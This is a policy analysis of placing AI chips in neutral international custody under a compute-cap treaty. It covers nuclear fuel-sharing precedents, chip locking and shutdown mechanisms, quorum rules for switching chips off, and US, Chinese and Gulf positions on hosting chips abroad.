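Others proposed different protections for a shared plant. *A Solution for the US–Iran Nuclear Standoff* (Luers, Pickering and Walsh, 2008) proposed a UN Security Council resolution that would automatically punish Iran if it nationalised the plant. *New multilateral approaches solving the nuclear energy dispute with Iran* (Heireng, Moezzi and Kippe, 2010) proposed not hiding the centrifuge technology, because Iran already had some of it. In one of the paper's models, Kazakhstan would supply the uranium, Iran would only enrich it, and South Africa would make the fuel. No enriched uranium would stay on Iranian soil, and Iran would depend on its partners for both the uranium and the finished fuel.

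Nobody built any of these plants, so the self-destruct mechanism remains untested. The evidence on milder ways of disabling centrifuges is discouraging. FPRI (2015), an American think tank, reported that the White House wanted Iran to disconnect its surplus centrifuges, store them under IAEA monitoring and disable them in a way that would be slow to reverse. This had been tried only in North Korea, which undid many of the steps faster than expected. For Iran, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not think of any method that would take more than six months to reverse. The White House did not intend to remove the parts whose loss would have made the machines permanently useless, so a self-destroying bearing might have kept them disabled for longer.

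### Ways to lock a chip

The simplest lock to describe is an expiring licence, a digital permit that an outside body signs and renews. The chip runs only while the licence is valid. The licence has to expire before someone who seizes the chips can finish a forbidden run, and a careful seizer would act just after a renewal to get almost the full licence period. A weekly licence would therefore be useless at a site that could finish the run in 7 hours, but adequate at one that would need 29 days.

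A licence that depends on the date also needs a clock that the seizer can't turn back. The licence could instead limit the number of operations. If each of 100,000 chips were licensed for fewer than 10^19 operations, the whole hall could not reach 10^24 before the licences ran out, however efficiently the seizer ran it. Permitted work would also use up the allowance, so busy chips would need a new licence at least every few hours.

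With remote shutdown, by contrast, the chips keep running until an order arrives. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But OpenAI runs that system on computers it controls, with staff who want it to work. Anyone who had seized a site would disconnect it from the network before starting a forbidden run. A shutdown order is therefore more useful against a rogue employee or a runaway program than against an army.

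A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is little help once whoever seized the chips has expelled the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version that acts automatically, with a secure processor attached to each AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could also control which other chips its chip communicates with, which could prevent thousands of chips from being used together in one large training run.

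The last option is to keep something essential in another country, as Heireng and colleagues' plan would have done with uranium and fuel-making. For chips, this could be the fast network equipment or a decryption key that the chips need to start up. Equipment is the weaker choice because whoever seizes the chips may be able to buy or build a replacement. A good key can't be guessed, but the chip has to hold the key or something derived from it while running, and whoever seizes the chip may be able to extract it. Scher and Thiergart name key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. Someone with the key could make a chip appear to be in a place it had left.

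A machine that can't do the forbidden thing at all would be better still. In 2006, Iran's chief negotiator spoke of modern centrifuges that permit only limited enrichment, and Lewis replied that no such centrifuge exists. Chips that can only run models that are already trained may be more realistic. Scher and Thiergart include them among the technologies that need an early start. But these chips would not make the millions of existing ones any safer, and anyone who seized the new chips could still use them to run copies of a dangerous model.

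### How far off are they?

MIRI estimates that locks able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, a figure it takes from Aarne and colleagues (2024). If serious work began in 2024, the locks would arrive between 2026 and 2029. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more optimistic about one version of the secure processor, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

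Those two years have now passed, and apparently no one has publicly demonstrated a chip lock that a major state could not break. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues still left tamper-resistant mechanisms for the treaty's members to develop. Until those mechanisms existed, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Better locks would later allow fewer inspections and more permitted uses. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would therefore have to begin with inspectors on site, and the choice of location would matter from the first day.

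### How many states should hold the switch?

A government that alone controls a remote lock can use it against other countries. Neither China nor the United States would want the other to be able to switch off its hospitals' computers. A quorum switch, which works only when a set number of states agree, is harder to abuse but also less likely to work in a real emergency.

Suppose ten states hold the switch and each has a 2% chance per year of triggering it wrongly, through error, malice or a stolen key. If these chances are independent and any one state can act alone, the probability of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is

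1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

If three states must agree, at least three have to go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.09%.

Suppose one of the ten states carries out a real seizure, and each of the other nine has a 50% chance of acting in time. Some might disbelieve the evidence, fear retaliation or be slow. The last column of the table shows what happens if the seizer can use threats or bribes to reduce each state's chance of acting to 30%.

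| States needed | Wrongful shutdown within a year | Works in a seizure, 50% chance each | Works in a seizure, 30% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 91% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 75% | 27% |

A switch that needs three of the ten states to trigger it almost never fires by mistake, but it works only about half the time when whoever seizes the chips can intimidate those states. Any eight states can block it by abstaining, because only two would be left. A superpower and seven governments that depend on it could block the switch this way without anyone openly defending the seizure.

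Assuming independence probably makes the larger quorums look too safe. Allies share intelligence, and one false report could persuade several of them at once. A 1% chance per year of a false alarm that convinced three allies would raise the risk of a wrongful three-state shutdown to about 1.1%, more than ten times the figure in the table. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring the three states to come from different alliances. On the other hand, the table counts wrongful orders toward the same quorum even if they are issued months apart. If each order lapsed after a day, independent mistakes would hardly ever coincide.

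If each of the nine founders in Forethought's AI project could use its off-switch alone, the same 2% risk for each would produce a wrongful shutdown in about 17% of years. If all nine had to agree, the United States could veto a shutdown aimed at itself. Forethought's milder version, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips, limits the damage from a mistake. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, a mistake by one of the eight smaller founders would destroy just under 2% of the chips on average. But those eight together could destroy only 15%, which would hardly slow down a government that had seized the rest.

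With ten members, the coal-and-steel model's 30% rule for switching off the machines would require three states, the same as the three-state switch in the table. With 40 members, it would require 12, and 12 governments seem unlikely to agree within 7 hours. A fixed number would be safer than a percentage if many countries joined.

### Pausing is cheaper than destroying

The right quorum also depends on whether the switch destroys the chips or only pauses them. If any one of ten states could destroy a $3 billion hall of 100,000 H100s, the expected loss from wrongful triggers would be roughly $550 million a year. If three had to agree, the expected loss would be under $3 million a year. A pause costs much less, about $7 million a day for a 100-megawatt site.

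It therefore makes sense to let any one state pause the chips for up to three days, but to require the agreement of three states to destroy them or keep them off for longer. The pause would give the other states time to check the evidence. A state could abuse this power by pausing the chips repeatedly, so the treaty would need to limit how often it could do so without other states' support.

If the chips run on expiring licences and eight of the ten states must sign each renewal, any three can stop the chips by doing nothing. A frightened or undecided government would then help to stop the seizer. However, ordinary delays could also shut the chips down. With weekly renewals and a 2% chance that any given state misses one, the chips would stop by mistake in about 4% of years. With renewals every six hours, this would happen in about 72% of years. Computers could sign automatically to prevent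 this, but then officials would have to stop the signatures after a seizure, and hesitation would again favour the seizer.

### Breaking the locks one chip at a time

Anyone who seizes the building can work on the locks with drills, microscopes and as many engineers as they can find. The locks will delay them longer if they have to break each one separately.

Suppose it does, and its technicians unlock r chips per second. Each chip joins the forbidden run as soon as it is free. After a time t, r × t chips are running, and on average they have been running for half that time. The time to threshold is therefore

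T = √(2C / (r × f × u))

where C, f and u are again the size of the forbidden run, the speed of each chip and its utilisation. If 100 technicians each need an hour per chip, they free 100 chips an hour. At 40% utilisation, the seizer reaches 10^24 FLOP in about five days instead of 7 hours, having unlocked only about 12,000 chips. With ten times as many technicians, it would take about a day and a half.

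The number of chips in the hall does not appear in this formula, so a larger hall gives the seizer no advantage as long as it already holds more chips than the seizer has time to unlock. If the other parties take three days to respond, they need locks that a seizer can't break faster than about 270 an hour. With such locks, they could tolerate sites much larger than the 9,700 chips that the same response time would otherwise allow.

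But the formula assumes that every lock takes separate work to break. If all the chips share a software flaw, or one stolen signing key can issue licences for all of them, the seizer can unlock the whole hall at once and again needs only 7 hours. Each chip should therefore have its own key, and the keys that sign licences should never be in the host country. Neither precaution protects against an undiscovered software flaw.

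A government planning to seize the chips can also practise beforehand. If it owns chips of the same type, it can take a few apart in its own laboratories and learn to break each lock in minutes instead of an hour. The other parties would see nothing unusual until it took the building. Tests by outside experts would give some idea of how long the locks might last, but the government would keep its best methods secret.

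### A few days are worth more in some places than others

Locks offer the least protection in the United States and China, the two countries where a seizure would be most dangerous. The United States has many chip engineers, including those at the company that designs the leading chips, and the country might have helped design the locks. China might understand the locks less well at first, but it could put a large number of people to work trying to break them. Locks are likely to hold longest in a small neutral host, which has few chip engineers.

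The other parties must also be able to act in the time the locks give them. If a neutral host seized a locked site, five days might be enough for the United States and China to cut the site's power or send troops. If the United States seized chips in Texas, China would have the same five days but could do little in that time short of attacking a nuclear-armed country.

If a lock took a major power several years to break, chips could be kept almost anywhere, because seized chips would be well on their way to being obsolete before anyone could use them. The record of disabled centrifuges gives no evidence that locks on existing machines last that long, and chips are lighter than centrifuges and easier to take to a laboratory. For now, a lock is a reason to accept a larger site or a slightly less reliable host, but a poor reason to leave the chips with a government that has the motive and the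 engineers to break it.

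## Would the states that own the chips place them abroad?

Most AI chips belong to companies in the United States and China, and nobody can force either government to give them up. A neutral depository would therefore need the consent of both. Governments have asked one another for decades to share control of uranium plants, mostly without success. American companies already place many AI chips abroad, but on terms that keep the owners in control.

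### Which nuclear proposals went ahead

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, asked a group of experts how countries might share the plants that make and reprocess nuclear fuel. In their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the experts judged each option mainly by how well it would prevent the spread of weapons and how reliably it would supply its members. They acknowledged that an arrangement seldom achieves either aim fully, and that achieving both is harder still. Chip custody has the same difficulty, because an owner wants a guarantee that it can always use its chips, while the other parties want to be able to stop it.

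The options range from written guarantees to shared ownership. Under the mildest option, a country forgoes its own plant in return for a promise of fuel from suppliers, governments or the IAEA, and no plant changes owners. Governments could also turn an existing national plant into a multinational one, or build a new plant together. The experts compared all of these with a national plant under inspection, the rough equivalent of home custody for chips.

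The experts thought a multinational staff would make it harder for a host to break out, but they recommended voluntary participation because states were unlikely to accept a binding rule. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member in good standing choose its own fuel cycle. The experts doubted that countries without nuclear weapons would give up that right unless the rule applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm. Smaller countries would probably raise the same objection to a chip treaty that sent their chips abroad and left American and Chinese ones at home.

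According to the IAEA report, past initiatives produced no tangible results because governments were not worried enough about proliferation, seldom had strong economic reasons to join, and cared most about their own supply. The report also cites national pride. It treats Urenco and Eurodif as successful precedents, though Iran would dispute that description of Eurodif.

Governments and industry made about a dozen proposals for assuring fuel supplies in those years, but few were carried out. The IAEA set up its bank in Kazakhstan, Russia set aside 120 tonnes of LEU at Angarsk, and the United States created its own reserve. Britain drew up a model agreement in which a supplier's government would promise not to interrupt enrichment for political reasons. Germany went further in 2007 and proposed an enrichment plant on land where the host would hand sovereign rights to the IAEA, but nobody built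 it.

The nuclear fuel schemes that went ahead required little of the owners. The Russian and American reserves stayed on Russian and American soil, and the IAEA bought the uranium it keeps in Kazakhstan. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Glaser (2009) describes the debate as largely a response to the risk that more countries would acquire sensitive fuel-cycle plants. The proposals were mainly meant to discourage newcomers, whereas chip custody would require the two leading owners to hand over chips they already have.

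### Iran wants its uranium on its own soil

In spring 2025, the United States and Iran discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for several countries, possibly including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States wanted the plant outside Iran, but Iran wanted it on its own soil. An Iranian official told Axios that a consortium in Iran might be worth considering but that one abroad was bound to fail. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the plan went no further.

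Iran was willing to discuss sharing a plant with its neighbours, provided the plant stayed within its reach if the partnership ended, so joint ownership does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The American and Chinese governments might likewise accept foreign engineers in their data centres well before they let any chips go abroad.

Moving Iran's existing stock of highly enriched uranium has proved no easier. In May 2026, Kazakhstan offered to take it, as Russia had repeatedly, according to Vesti.az's *Иран заявил об отказе передавать обогащенный уран России*. On 11 November, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out both offers. He said that not "a single atom" of the enriched material would leave the country and that Iran had told Moscow so, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported. Inspectors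 don't know how much of the stock survived the bombing of June 2025 or where it is.

Vesti.az adds that Iran wants the uranium for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. It also cites anonymous sources who told Al Arabiya that Iran had agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, the level its main civilian facilities need. If the sources are right, Iran would accept a cap on enrichment but not foreign custody of its uranium.

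Iran was more willing to send its uranium abroad under the 2015 nuclear deal, which brought it relief from sanctions, and it shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia. The United States left the deal in 2018 and has since bombed Iran. The stockpile is now one of the few things Iran has to bargain with. Owners may be more willing to send a stockpile abroad when relations are improving and the reward is large, but the United States and China would probably consider neutral custody only once each feared the other's AI programme.

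Iran is an imperfect guide because it was asked to send its enriched uranium to Kazakhstan, while the United States was not asked to do the same. A chip treaty could require equal steps from both rivals, but both could refuse much more easily than Iran could.

### American chips in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. Of these, 100,000 a year would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres. The Emirates also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own.

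Saudi Arabia's deal was closer to an ordinary sale. Nvidia agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 of its GB300 model. Export approvals came more slowly and covered fewer chips than these announcements implied. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

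Those requirements restrain the buyers. The American government wanted to keep China from getting the chips or access to them. None of the announced terms gives the Emirates a right to stop an American company that trains too large a model. The Emirates could cut off the power, as any host could, but they would be breaking their promises rather than enforcing a treaty.

| | Commercial hosting | Custody under a compute cap |
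|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the site | The owner, with government approval | The parties to the treaty |
| Who runs the chips | The owner or its contractor | An international body or joint staff |
| Can the owner take them back? | Yes, subject to its contracts and local law | Only with the body's approval |
| Who can stop a training run | Mainly the owner | The body and the rival governments |
| Main danger the rules address | Theft or diversion by the host and others | Misuse by the owner, the host or anyone else |

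The Emirates would also make a poor neutral host. G42 develops AI itself. If its 100,000 chips a year were comparable to those in Abilene, one year's supply could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The country has joined an American-led pact on AI supply chains, and Iranian drones have reached its data centres.

Still, these deals show that owners will put expensive chips abroad for business reasons, and those reasons are getting stronger. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis by AGSI, a Washington think tank on the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In another survey, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Grid limits could also delay about a fifth of planned projects worldwide. AGSI reports that Silicon Valley is exploring foreign sites as a result, and that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are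 competing to host them. A company that can't get a permit at home might not object much to a neutral country that offered land and power, though its government would be harder to persuade.

### The hub in the Philippines

The pact that the Emirates joined is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain with trusted partners. In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Philippine government has agreed to develop a large industrial hub under the initiative at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The hub would cover about 16 square kilometres and include data centres.

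The hub's value as a precedent depends on whose law applies inside it. If Philippine courts can give orders to the operators and Philippine police can enforce them, Manila has a means of stopping misuse. If the site had the kind of immunity that Estonia's servers have in Luxembourg, the chips would effectively be in American custody, because American companies could train what they liked there and Manila could do little short of cutting the power. Germany's 2007 proposal would have given such rights to an international agency, which is very different from giving them to one of the rivals.

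China could hardly accept the hub as neutral, since Pax Silica exists largely to protect technology from China. But the protests there are relevant to neutral hosts too. Maxwell reports that more than 70 Philippine organisations have formed a network against the project. They fear that it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that it would use up to 90 million litres of water a day. A host government might sign a custody treaty and then find that its voters would not accept the buildings. Storing the chips unused would be easier to defend locally, because a warehouse needs little water or power.

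### Trump's tax and the talk of guard rails

On 20 November 2026, Donald Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He said his administration would not let a planned site in Finland go ahead (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not name the company, but Google had said in September that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish sites (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them".

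The threat is far from being policy. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reported that Trump had not yet told his officials about it, and none of that day's White House releases set out a plan. Nothing more seems to have come of it by early December. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) notes that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections. The president could still obstruct foreign sites by other means, such as refusing export licences for chips.

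The remarks are hard to reconcile with Trump's Gulf deals or with Pax Silica. But they suggest how an American president might react to a treaty that sent chips abroad permanently and let China help decide how they were used. Finland is a NATO ally, and the chips there would have remained under an American company's control.

Local politics, however, creates pressure to build abroad. Bragg cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, in which voters favoured limiting data centres in 52 of 53 ballot measures up to November 2026. If American communities keep rejecting data centres, companies will have more reason to lobby for foreign sites, and a later administration may give in.

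At the same press conference, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, but gave no details. The two governments had held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Later that month, their leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

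These contacts could lead to a deal on computing, but so far none is known to limit training or cover where chips are kept. Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### What China has said and what it might want

China's public position is friendlier to common rules. In October 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson also called for international cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Wang's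 remarks, like Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control, leave open whether China would put its own chips in another country.

Chinese companies do use chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could rent Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China. But they went abroad to get more computing than they could at home, and a depository that took chips away from China would leave them with less.

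China might gain more than the United States from neutral custody, because far more American chips would leave their owner's reach. But chips are scarcer in China, and China distrusts equipment that Americans may control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. China would probably want its own staff, as well as the host, to guard the chips it deposited.

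### Starting with chips that owners can spare

Owners would lose least by depositing chips they aren't using, such as those the draft treaty keeps switched off and the older chips that cloud companies retire every few years. Retired chips still matter for a cap. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 300,000 of them equal about 95,000 H100s. Their owners would lose little by storing them abroad, and doing so would keep them off the second-hand market.

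New chips could also go straight from the factory to the neutral country as old ones at home wore out. If a country replaced a sixth of its stock each year, half would be abroad after three years and all of it after six. No working data centre would have to close to move its chips. Governments may find it easier to give up chips they have not yet received, although companies would still object to losing control of them.

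However, small deposits do little to prevent a breakout at home. Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents and can run those it keeps at home at 40% utilisation.

| Share sent abroad | Chips left at home | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| Half | 500,000 | 84 minutes | 6 days |
| 90% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 2.9 days | About 10 months |

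With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the country would have to send 99% of its chips abroad to give the others even three days to respond. A first deposit of 5% or 10% would be useful mainly as a trial of the host, the seals and the release rules. It would also act as a bond, since a country that broke the cap could lose its deposit. The bond would be weak, because a hundred thousand H100s are worth only about $3 billion, and a government that expected a decisive lead from a forbidden model would willingly give that up.

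### Equal numbers or equal shares?

Rivals could try to keep the arrangement fair by sending matched batches of chips abroad, but they would have to agree on what counts as a match. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%. Call these 75 and 14 units. If each deposited ten units, the United States would have 65 left at home and China would have four. China would surely refuse, because the American advantage at home would grow from about 5 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

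If each deposited half its stock, the ratio of their remaining stocks would stay the same. But the United States would send 37.5 units and China seven, and American critics would call that a bad trade. A third rule would set the same ceiling on what each may keep at home, for example four units. That would protect the cap best, since both would need the same time to break out with the chips they kept. But the United States would have to deposit 71 units and China only ten.

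It seems most plausible to begin with each side placing an equal share of its chips abroad, because neither loses its relative position while the host is still unproven. If the cap is strict, a low common ceiling would have to come later. The parties should write this step into the original treaty, or the United States could stop at equal shares, which suit it.

Inspectors would also need a reliable count of the chips each country had before the first shipment. If every country had to deposit the same fraction of its chips, a government that hid a tenth of them would deposit too few and keep the hidden ones.

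### Guaranteeing use and paying for losses

Guaranteed remote use would remove much of the financial objection, because owners could keep serving their customers from the foreign site. The treaty could forbid the host from interrupting permitted work. But the guarantee needs an exception for suspected breakout, and owners will worry that a rival might abuse that exception. The three-day limit on a pause ordered by a single state would ease that worry.

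The IAEA's experts concluded that a supply guarantee also needs a back-up source. With ten sites of 100,000 chips each, every site could keep a tenth of its capacity free for emergencies. If one site failed, the other nine could supply 90,000 chips' worth of computing, nearly enough to replace it. In normal times the spare capacity would be idle, unless the owners used it for work they could interrupt.

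A compensation fund could cover chips that a host withheld or an invader destroyed. If a site with $3 billion worth of chips had a 1% chance of loss each year, a fair premium would be about $30 million a year, which is little more than 1% of what a new 100-megawatt site earns, by the Carnegie Endowment's figures. Private insurers often exclude war, so governments would have to back the fund. They should pay into it before any chips arrive so that owners don't have to rely on a later settlement, since Iran waited 12 years for its money from France.

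If the treaty also limited chip production, an owner that lost its chips could not replace them with money alone. It would also need the right to buy new chips above its normal quota, and the international body would place these at another supervised site. With these guarantees, a company might have almost no preference between a neutral site and one at home. Its government would still be giving up the option of breaking the agreement, and no payment would make up for that loss.
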